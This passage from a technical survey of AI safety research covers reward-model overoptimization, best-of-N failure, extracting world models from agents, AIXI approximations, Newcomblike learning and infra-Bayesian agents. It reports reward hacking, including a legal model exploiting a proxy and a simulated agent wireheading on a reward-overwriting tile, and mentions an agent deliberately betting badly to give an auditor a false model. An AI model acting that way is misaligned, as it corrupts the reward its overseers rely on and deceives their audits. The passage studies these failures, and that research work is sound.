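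The penalties being compared differ in strictness as well as shape. All the runs used the same weight of β = 1, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so the Rényi runs were under a stricter penalty. Repeating the KL runs with larger weights would show how much of the benefit comes from the shape.

### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

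In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing a language model against a learned reward model first raises and then lowers the score from a "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment. If reward models are light-tailed, the theorem for independent errors predicts no such decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption does not hold here, because responses with large errors may also tend to be bad.

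They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. V is standard normal. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Anyone who accepts only responses with a proxy score above 6 will get almost exclusively mediocre ones, because they outnumber the truly excellent ones by more than a million to one. As the threshold rises, average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses a higher V still makes it easier to pass the threshold.)

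*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since formalized the problem and proved results without the independence assumption. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimization becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a case with right and wrong answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that scores are normal, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with N and then falls toward zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring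 correct one at roughly

N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

For example, suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Choosing the better-scoring of two answers raises the chance of being right from 50% to about 60%. The formula puts the turning point at about 7 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, the turning point moves to about 3,000. A tester who tried up to 100 answers would see a clear failure in the first case and only improvement in the second.

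Experiments on synthetic data and on scores from real reward models were consistent with these predictions. Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require known correct answers. It fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. The method cannot detect when this assumption is false, so the assumption plays the same role as θ in Karwowski and colleagues' rule.

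*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, strengthening best-of-N selection either moves true reward in one direction throughout or reverses it exactly once, so there is at most one turning point to find. An agent crossing a polytope has no such guarantee, because its path can turn at every boundary.

The amount of human feedback also limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can improve true reward by no more than

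σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of this bound. Up to a point, true reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the example with two normal distributions. Beyond that point the comparisons contain no further information to exploit, so the sensible KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

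To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. A curve based on √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in every setting and fit clearly better than curves based on M or √M. Its advantage over log M was much weaker. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2% of the variation against 99.0% for log M, and with noisy labels log M fit that proxy slightly better. The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic returns to data more firmly than it supports the exact formula. Under that formula, √(log M) rises by only about 40% when the data grow from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

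Early stopping helps only if the true reward rises at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward favored surface features of its answers. The proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward hovered around zero, with no peak at which to stop. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. This matches the paper's proposition that once the model has found the best strategy for the proxy, correctness no longer influences what it learns.

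In such cases the reward itself has to change. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses. Language models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, which keeps them close to the starting model, but those trained on the pessimistic reward model did better without it.

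## Recovering a world model from an agent that breaks the theorem's assumptions

Designers may know less about the environment than their agent does, and then they cannot predict what its plans will lead to. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. An outsider can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Another version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (with Alexis Bellot as a fourth author), tests this method on agents too unreliable for the theorem to cover.

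Several AI safety proposals depend on having a world model, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. But agents trained without an explicit model may become capable in settings that nobody else can model. The theorem suggests a way around this, because the model an outsider can extract from the agent becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

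The environment is an MDP without rewards. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is its number of subgoals, so "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has a depth of 2. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

The failure rate δ expresses regret as a fraction. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

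√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this bound for P = 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | no bound | no bound |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one on goals of depth 501 must still encode fairly accurate probabilities. But if it always fails at even one goal that an optimal agent could achieve, δ is 1 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any accuracy.

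An agent that cares only about the next step has to know which action is most likely to reach each set of states, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

### One either-or goal

Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30% of the time, and an outsider wants to recover this number. The outsider asks the agent to try the action ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. The agent can press a red button first and then reach the state at most k times, or press a blue button first and then reach it more than k times. The agent's first move shows which outcome it is betting on.

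| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As k rises, an optimal agent switches from blue to red at k = 3, which gives the right answer, 3/10. In general, the agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one success of the mean. With an optimal agent and 25 tries (a depth of 51), the error is therefore at most 0.04. The general bound of 0.10 is looser because it covers every failure rate.

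With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may choose the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The agent could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

The method handles rare events poorly. If the action causes an accident 1% of the time, 25 tries will probably produce none, so an optimal agent bets on "at most 0" and the method estimates the accident probability as zero. Safety work is often about such events, and recovering their probabilities requires much deeper goals.

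### Agents that fail some goals completely

The experiment in *General agents contain world models* used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from random trajectories of 11 different lengths, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The experiment used a simpler form of the either-or goal, in which the agent bets on a run of successes or a run of failures.

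At every depth, every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. The table shows their average error.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Long goals turn small mistakes into near-total failures. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.45 and the agent estimates it at 0.55. If the agent can aim for either 50 successes in a row or 50 failures in a row, it chooses successes. Its chance of reaching the goal is then less than 1/20,000 of what it would have been with failures, so its failure rate is almost exactly 1. But even the better choice would work only about once in ten trillion attempts, so the mistake has little practical importance.

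The experimenters therefore replaced the worst-case failure rate with the average failure rate over the goals they asked about. For each agent, they estimated the greatest depth at which this average stayed at or below 0.04. Across agents, the error in the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem's bound does.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because average regret on such goals is already close to a measure of model error. In the ten-try example, an agent that put the probability at 0.4 instead of 0.3 would switch at k = 4 and bet badly on only one of the 11 goals from k = 0 to k = 10. Its failure rate would be 46% on that goal but only 4% on average. With 100 tries, its worst failure rate would be 98% and its average about 7%. As the number of tries grows, the average approaches 10%, exactly the error in the agent's estimate,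 because the agent bets badly whenever k/n lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The bets on runs work in a similar way, so we should expect average regret and model error to fall together.

The table also shows that increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error, and that the amount of training mattered much more. At depth 600, twenty times as much data cut the error by a factor of 5, close to the factor of √20, or about 4.5, expected for ordinary sampling error. The method seems to have recovered what each agent had learned, and most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves.

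The most serious limitation is that every agent built an explicit model from its training trajectory and planned with it. The extraction method had no access to this model, but the experiment still only shows that the method can recover a model from an agent designed to have one. The experiment did not include agents that were not designed to have one, and the theorem is more surprising for those agents.

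The ten agents at each training length also differed only in their training trajectories, so the reported uncertainty covers variation between trajectories but not between environments. A different sampling distribution could give different numbers, as with the random environments in the study of flawed rewards. For example, an environment with a locked door would have regions that random wandering seldom reaches.

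### Larger agents without a built-in model

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) extracts world models from neural networks trained without an explicit model. The agents learned through a form of Q-learning, which ties an action's value to the reward and the value of the next state. Anyone who has an action's values for enough goals can work backward to the next state.

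One goal may not be enough to recover the world model. If two cells of a maze are equally far from the goal, they have the same value, so you can't tell from an action's value which of them it leads to. In a finite environment with random transitions, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.

In practice the method worked with far fewer goals. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, the agent trained on four target positions for the fingertip. Its value estimates were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal at three unfamiliar goals, including a target velocity, although the original agent's rewards had depended only on position.

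Theory doesn't explain why four goals are enough in a continuous environment. The agent's network may have learned more than its goals required, or the extraction procedure may favor smooth, realistic dynamics. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues extracted models from one agent trained on target positions and another trained on target velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with very different goals can learn similar models, but a bias in the extraction procedure could also produce this similarity.

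The extraction method alone can't explain the accuracy of the recovered models, because it would then have produced good models from weak agents too. Across networks of different sizes in Reacher, agents with higher returns tended to yield models with lower error, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and error.

These experiments don't test the original theorem, because they use the agent's value estimates and reward functions as well as its choices. Many agents, including most language models, don't compute such values. The original method uses only choices, but the agent must be competent at a very large number of goals. Letcher and colleagues count these goals as the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which gives 100,000 goals for 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50. Nobody seems to have applied the choice-only method to a large trained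 network.

### Which parts of the model to trust

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent meets the theorem's conditions. They consider deterministic agents that respond only to the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is even slightly suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to make the agent exceed that rate, because small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent whose chance of completing a task is 99% of the best possible has only about 5% of the best possible chance of completing it 300 times in a row. This doesn't refute the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it makes universal competence an unpromising assumption.

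They propose certifying one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The new bound is tighter than the original when δ is small and the goals are moderately deep. In one comparison at n = 100, the new bound was 0.67 percentage points and the original was 5.31. At higher failure rates, the original eventually becomes tighter as depth increases. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the new bound never falls below 0.03, while the original approaches zero.

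To decide whether to certify a transition, the procedure needs the true probability or a good estimate of it, and it checks whether this value lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. In tests with 20 states and 5 actions, estimates for certified transitions improved with depth, while estimates for the others stayed poor. This is partly to be expected, because certification selects transitions using the same probabilities that the agent's choices are meant to reveal. Lu and colleagues present certification as an audit in a trusted test environment, which is reasonable, but it cannot help designers learn about a world that only the agent understands.

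A second test used a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the experimenters placed them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agents in both tests again planned with a model built from their own experience.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false environment in which the same behavior would count as competent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell whether the recovered model describes the real environment. *General agents contain world models* includes the related result that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. An auditor might find this more useful than an accurate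 model of the environment, since it could show what the agent is mistaken about. But the agent has to be trying to achieve the goals it receives, because one that deliberately bet badly would give the auditor a false model of its beliefs.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions by proof, without running any agents.

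For agents that randomize, the outsider looks at which first move is more probable. The failure rate now has to be below 1/2, because an agent with a failure rate of 1/2 could choose every bet by flipping a fair coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound still shrinks as one over the square root of the depth, but it is weaker than in the original theorem. With P = 0.5 and 25 tries, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10 for an optimal agent, and about 0.28 instead of 0.13 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.4.

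The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all. To press the right button, the agent only needs to know which bet has the better odds. The goals have no time limit, so it can then wander at random and will eventually have tried the action often enough. It may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this depends heavily on the setup. The theorem might be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long, or if goals were defined by what the agent observes instead of by the true state. In the second case, an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The proof does relax the assumption of full observation, but only for goals that make observation unnecessary.

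Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. Written out in full, the either-or goal with ten tries has 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. These are similar to the goals in the 2025 experiment. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 1/2, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

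### What counts as a world model

The random wanderer also makes the theorem's conclusion less surprising. An agent could pass every test in the proof with a table of transition probabilities and no ability to plan a route. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) similarly point out that succeeding at the proof's goals is equivalent to modeling the individual transition probabilities, and they find the goals unnatural.

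Harwood and colleagues ask instead how much an observer learns about the environment from a policy that is optimal for one ordinary reward function. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Specifying the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies on average about a fortieth of a bit for each. Even an optimal agent therefore reveals very little about its environment if it has only one goal. They prove this only for optimal, deterministic agents without memory, and leave suboptimal agents to future work.

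Researchers disagree about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. The theorem would be almost trivial under such a broad definition. Richens and colleagues define a world model more narrowly, as an approximation of the transition probabilities with a known error bound, which makes the result substantive.

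Recovering the probabilities from an agent's choices shows only that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct them. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that this doesn't show the agent uses them to plan, so it's more accurate to say that the agent contains a world model than that it needs one. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks look instead for patterns of activity that represent, for example, the current position in a board game. Their methods can find knowledge that can't be recovered from choices alone, because an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly.

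## Small working versions of agents that cannot be computed

The agents in the last section learned worlds with 20 states. Some theorists ask instead how an agent should act if it knows only that some computer program could generate its world. The best-known answer is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average over all such worlds, if simpler worlds count for more. Kim and Lee note in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) that safety researchers also use AIXI as a model of a powerful, goal-driven AI. But no computer can run AIXI, so every experiment must use a smaller substitute.

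### Why AIXI is out of reach

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. After each observation, AIXI multiplies every weight by the probability that the environment gave to that observation and rescales the weights. It considers everything that could follow each action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

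AIXI considers infinitely many environments, plans without end, and depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no program can calculate in general. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, so no program that keeps revising its answer is guaranteed to eventually settle on AIXI's choice. Such a program does exist for a version of AIXI that only has to come close to the optimum, but nobody would know when it had settled.

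A less ambitious ideal is also impossible to compute. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent eventually learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. For a deterministic agent, this is because anyone who has its program can write an environment that runs the program to predict the agent's next action and rewards a different one.

AIXI fails this standard too, because it may stop exploring too soon. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the extreme case of a "dogmatic" prior, which makes AIXI almost certain that it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI therefore always follows that policy and cannot discover that its belief is wrong.

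### Cutting AIXI down to size

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran small versions of AIXI and its relatives in AIXIjs, a browser-based program (*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017). Their standard test is a 10-by-10 maze with one dispenser, a tile that gives the agent 100 points on 75% of steps. The agent loses 1 point for each step on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It observes only which neighboring tiles are walls.

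| Part of AIXI | Replacement | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| All computable environments | 100 mazes that differ only in where the dispenser is | A 6-by-6 grid with two types of tile already has 70 billion layouts |
| Unlimited planning | Six steps | With γ = 0.99, six steps carry 6% of the weight of the future |
| Exact expectation | 600 sampled futures | Six steps allow 15,625 sequences of actions |

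In some runs, the agent instead had separate beliefs about each tile, which let it be unsure about the walls as well.

An earlier thesis on the software, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), includes a comparison that isolates the planner's errors. One agent had the true maze as its only hypothesis, so it had nothing to learn. It still earned less than the best policy, because the planner did not exclude plans in which a step left and a step right cancel out, and it wasted samples on them. With more samples, its reward approached the optimum.

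In a second environment, a patient policy earned 1,000 every six steps and a greedy one earned 4 per step. Even with full knowledge, the agent found the patient policy only if it planned at least six steps ahead and used a suitable value for the setting that controls how widely the planner searches.

### Effects of the theory and effects of the cuts

Some results follow from the theory. Two of the agents seek observations they consider improbable, while a third seeks information that changes its beliefs. When Aslanides put a tile that produced random noise next to the starting position, the first two watched it indefinitely and the third explored normally. In the ordinary maze, with separate beliefs about each tile, the information-seeking agent visited 98.8% of reachable tiles in 200 steps, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the other two. The gap between the other two probably comes from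 the planner, which needs rewards to have an upper limit, because one agent's rewards have none.

Aslanides also built a dogmatic agent, which believed that the tiles next to it were probably traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner and took a penalty of 1 per step. Its short planning horizon may have contributed to this. A far-sighted agent that expected to find the dispenser would earn about 75 per step if it escaped, so it should stay only if it thought a trap was more than 95% likely.

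Thompson sampling produced the most striking mismatch with theory. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts on it for a while and then draws again. Unlike AIXI, it provably approaches optimal behavior on average over time. Yet it did worse than the AIXI-style agent in the maze, and none of its 50 runs found the dispenser within 50 steps.

Aslanides gives two reasons why Thompson sampling did poorly. The agent waited at each imagined dispenser for a whole planning period, although four steps without a payout are enough to rule out a tile with 99% confidence. If the imagined dispenser was more than six steps away, the planner's search did not reach it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) found that Thompson sampling did about as well as two other agents on 10-by-10 grids but worse on 20-by-20 ones, probably for the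 second reason. The theorem covers only behavior in the limit, so it is a poor guide to which agent to run for 200 steps.

The agents that seek improbable observations collected more reward than the AIXI-style agent, because the dispenser happened to be the maze's only source of randomness. Aslanides had expected the AIXI-style agent's reward to be an upper limit, and it remains unexplained why the other agents exceeded it. Giving the AIXI-style agent's planner 2,000 samples made little difference. Part of the answer may be that the limit holds on average over all 100 positions of the dispenser, whereas every run used the same maze, and an agent that is best on average can still lose in one maze. Moving the dispenser at random between runs would test this.

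The two accounts also differ on how the choice of hypotheses affects performance. In the thesis, the AIXI-style agent earned considerably less with separate beliefs about each tile than with the list of 100 mazes. Aslanides and colleagues state that it performed significantly better with separate beliefs. In both accounts, it explored more with separate beliefs.

More recent tests are still small. Kim and Lee designed an agent that predicts its own future reward for each action and does no planning. They proved that it comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the limit if its hypotheses include the truth about those rewards. A computable version earned more reward than an AIXI approximation in the same computing time on three tasks: rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a simplified form of poker and a 4-by-4 grid. The AIXI approximation can play optimally when given orders of magnitude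 more computation, so the experiment is mainly about how much computation planning takes.

### A tile that overwrites the reward

Another AIXIjs maze contains a tile that alters the agent's sensors so that it perceives every later reward as roughly 10^16. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until it was within six steps of the tile. It then went straight to the tile, and afterward it had no reason to prefer one action over another.

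This behavior, known as wireheading, follows from maximizing a reward signal and does not depend on the approximations. The dispenser can give at most 600 reward in six steps, so even a one-in-ten-trillion chance that the tile works would make the tile the better choice. The short horizon only delayed the behavior, and an agent that planned further ahead would have headed for the tile sooner. Someone who stopped the run early would have seen a well-behaved agent.

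*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used AIXIjs to test agents with a milder temptation. One of 25 tiles showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The paper compared a Q-learning agent with a quantilizing agent, which is supposed to pick at random among all tiles that show a reward above some threshold and then stay there. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column gives the values implied by the definition of the quantilizing agent.

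| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Implied by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the paper's theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.64 if a fifth of the tiles show a reward that high. Only the grid with four goals meets this condition, and its result exceeds the guarantee. The other two grids relax the condition. All three thresholds select the same tiles, so the three versions should behave identically. With one goal, they differed by far too much for chance to explain, so the program probably ran a somewhat different agent from the one in the theorem.

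### Environments that respond to the policy

AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing another AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a "reflective" variant that avoids this problem but still assumes unlimited computation. Ordinary learning agents have a related problem when others anticipate their actions. For example, drivers may cut off self-driving cars they know to be cautious.

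The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, but people who take only the opaque box tend to end up with more money.

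*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) has an agent face Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The predictor knows the agent's policy, including the probability p that the agent will take one box.

| p | Reward for taking one box | Reward for taking both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

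The best policy is to always take one box. But a value-based learner, such as Q-learning, estimates the reward for each action under its current policy. In every row, taking both boxes looks better by 5, so the learner shifts toward it and ends up with 5 instead of 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is a best choice given how the environment responds to that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner ends up almost always choosing the action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Q-learning and Sarsa meet the second condition if they use suitable learning rates, keep trying every action and face an environment that responds smoothly to the policy. An agent that stops exploring early could still end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem,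 because it might never learn that taking both pays more.

A ratifiable policy always exists in such an environment, but the learner may not reach it. Bell and colleagues tested this with a problem in which an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death tends to wait in whichever city the agent's policy favors. In one version, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time is both the optimal policy and the only ratifiable one. Boltzmann-rational learners reliably found this policy when their temperature fell slowly enough. The experiment used at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each cooling rate.

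The learners did not settle on a strategy in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. The figures show five runs each for a Boltzmann-rational learner and one that explores at random 1% of the time. The learner that explores at random kept switching between moves, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither learner can settle.

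Settling on a ratifiable policy would not help here, because the only one is to play all three moves equally often, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock draws every time and averages 0, but it is not ratifiable because paper would then win. A method that scores whole policies, like the evolution strategy in the interruption experiments, could avoid this problem.

### Planning for the worst hypothesis

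Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, addresses cases where the environment depends on the agent's policy and cases where none of the agent's hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version of an infra-Bayesian agent, for problems with a single state. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds the reward they would have brought to an offset attached to each hypothesis. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. As a useful check of the code, the agent behaved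 exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent on four bandit problems when its set contained only one hypothesis.

The next test had two arms that paid 1 or 0. The chance of a payout could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case, so some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

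In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 1 and 10 and the predictor has an accuracy of α. As the probability of taking one box increases, the average reward changes at a rate of 10(2α − 1) − 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched from two boxes to one at exactly that point. However, it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that compared whole policies with this formula would make the same choice, with or without a worst-case rule. This made the test much easier than the one Bell and colleagues' learners faced.

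The last test involved learning to choose between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with either the correct probability or a badly wrong one. The figures imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull.

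| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
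| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without needing a good prior, but its advantage depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent's prior is. On average, each pull of the better arm loses 10 in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better will therefore avoid it if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4%. The experiment tested only priors of 1% and 99%, but a 50% prior, the obvious choice for someone with no information, would have been enough to make the agent avoid that arm.

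The caution also led to high regret when nearly all worlds were safe. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was then 39.6 out of a possible 40. It learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided that arm on almost every pull. Choosing at random would have halved the regret in a safe world.

### From single states to rich environments

The infra-Bayesian tests never use a world that is missing from both agents' lists of hypotheses, the situation that most motivates the theory. In the trap problem, the Bayesian agent considered the true world from the start but gave it too little weight. The AIXIjs runs have the same limitation, since the true maze was always one of the 100.

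A problem with one state also never requires the agent to plan. The offset matters most when an observation changes what an agent can do later, but these pulls have no lasting consequences. Aryal and colleagues say work on multi-step decisions is under way.

The trap problem always included a safe arm, but a rich environment may not have one. The dogmatic agent in the maze stayed in its corner because its prior made traps likely. An infra-Bayesian agent would stay there if its set included the hypothesis that every neighboring tile was a trap, however unlikely that was. To make it move, its designers would have to leave that hypothesis out, and choosing the set could then be as hard as choosing a prior.

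Bell and colleagues' result carries over to larger problems more easily because it is negative. Newcomb's problem, which has one state, is enough to refute the general claim that value-based learners find the best policy. Their theorem about ratifiable policies also covers environments with many states, but their results on how often an agent takes each action when it never settles on a policy apply only to problems with one state.

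## What a simulation can and cannot show about a theorem

One counterexample can refute a general claim, as Newcomb's problem did for value-based learners, but no number of successful runs can prove one.

No simulation can refute a valid theorem. If a simulation seems to produce an exception under the theorem's conditions, the program has a bug or someone has misread the conditions. But simulation can expose a misprint or a faulty proof. For example, the misprinted formula in Wängberg and colleagues' theorem gives 1 instead of 1.083 as the value of deferring to a perfect human in the normal example, and a few thousand simulated games would reveal the difference.

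Simulations are more useful outside a theorem's conditions, where a single case can refute an extrapolation or show that a condition isn't necessary. For example, Thompson sampling provably approaches optimal behavior over time, so someone might expect it to do well in a small maze, but it did not in Aslanides's runs. In *General agents contain world models*, the extraction method recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed some goals completely, although the theorem gives no guarantee for such agents.

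Estimating how often a conclusion holds outside the theorem's conditions requires many cases, and the estimate depends on how those cases are chosen. Karwowski and colleagues made an estimate of this kind when they found that true reward dropped in 19.3% of runs.

### Three hundred runs without a failure

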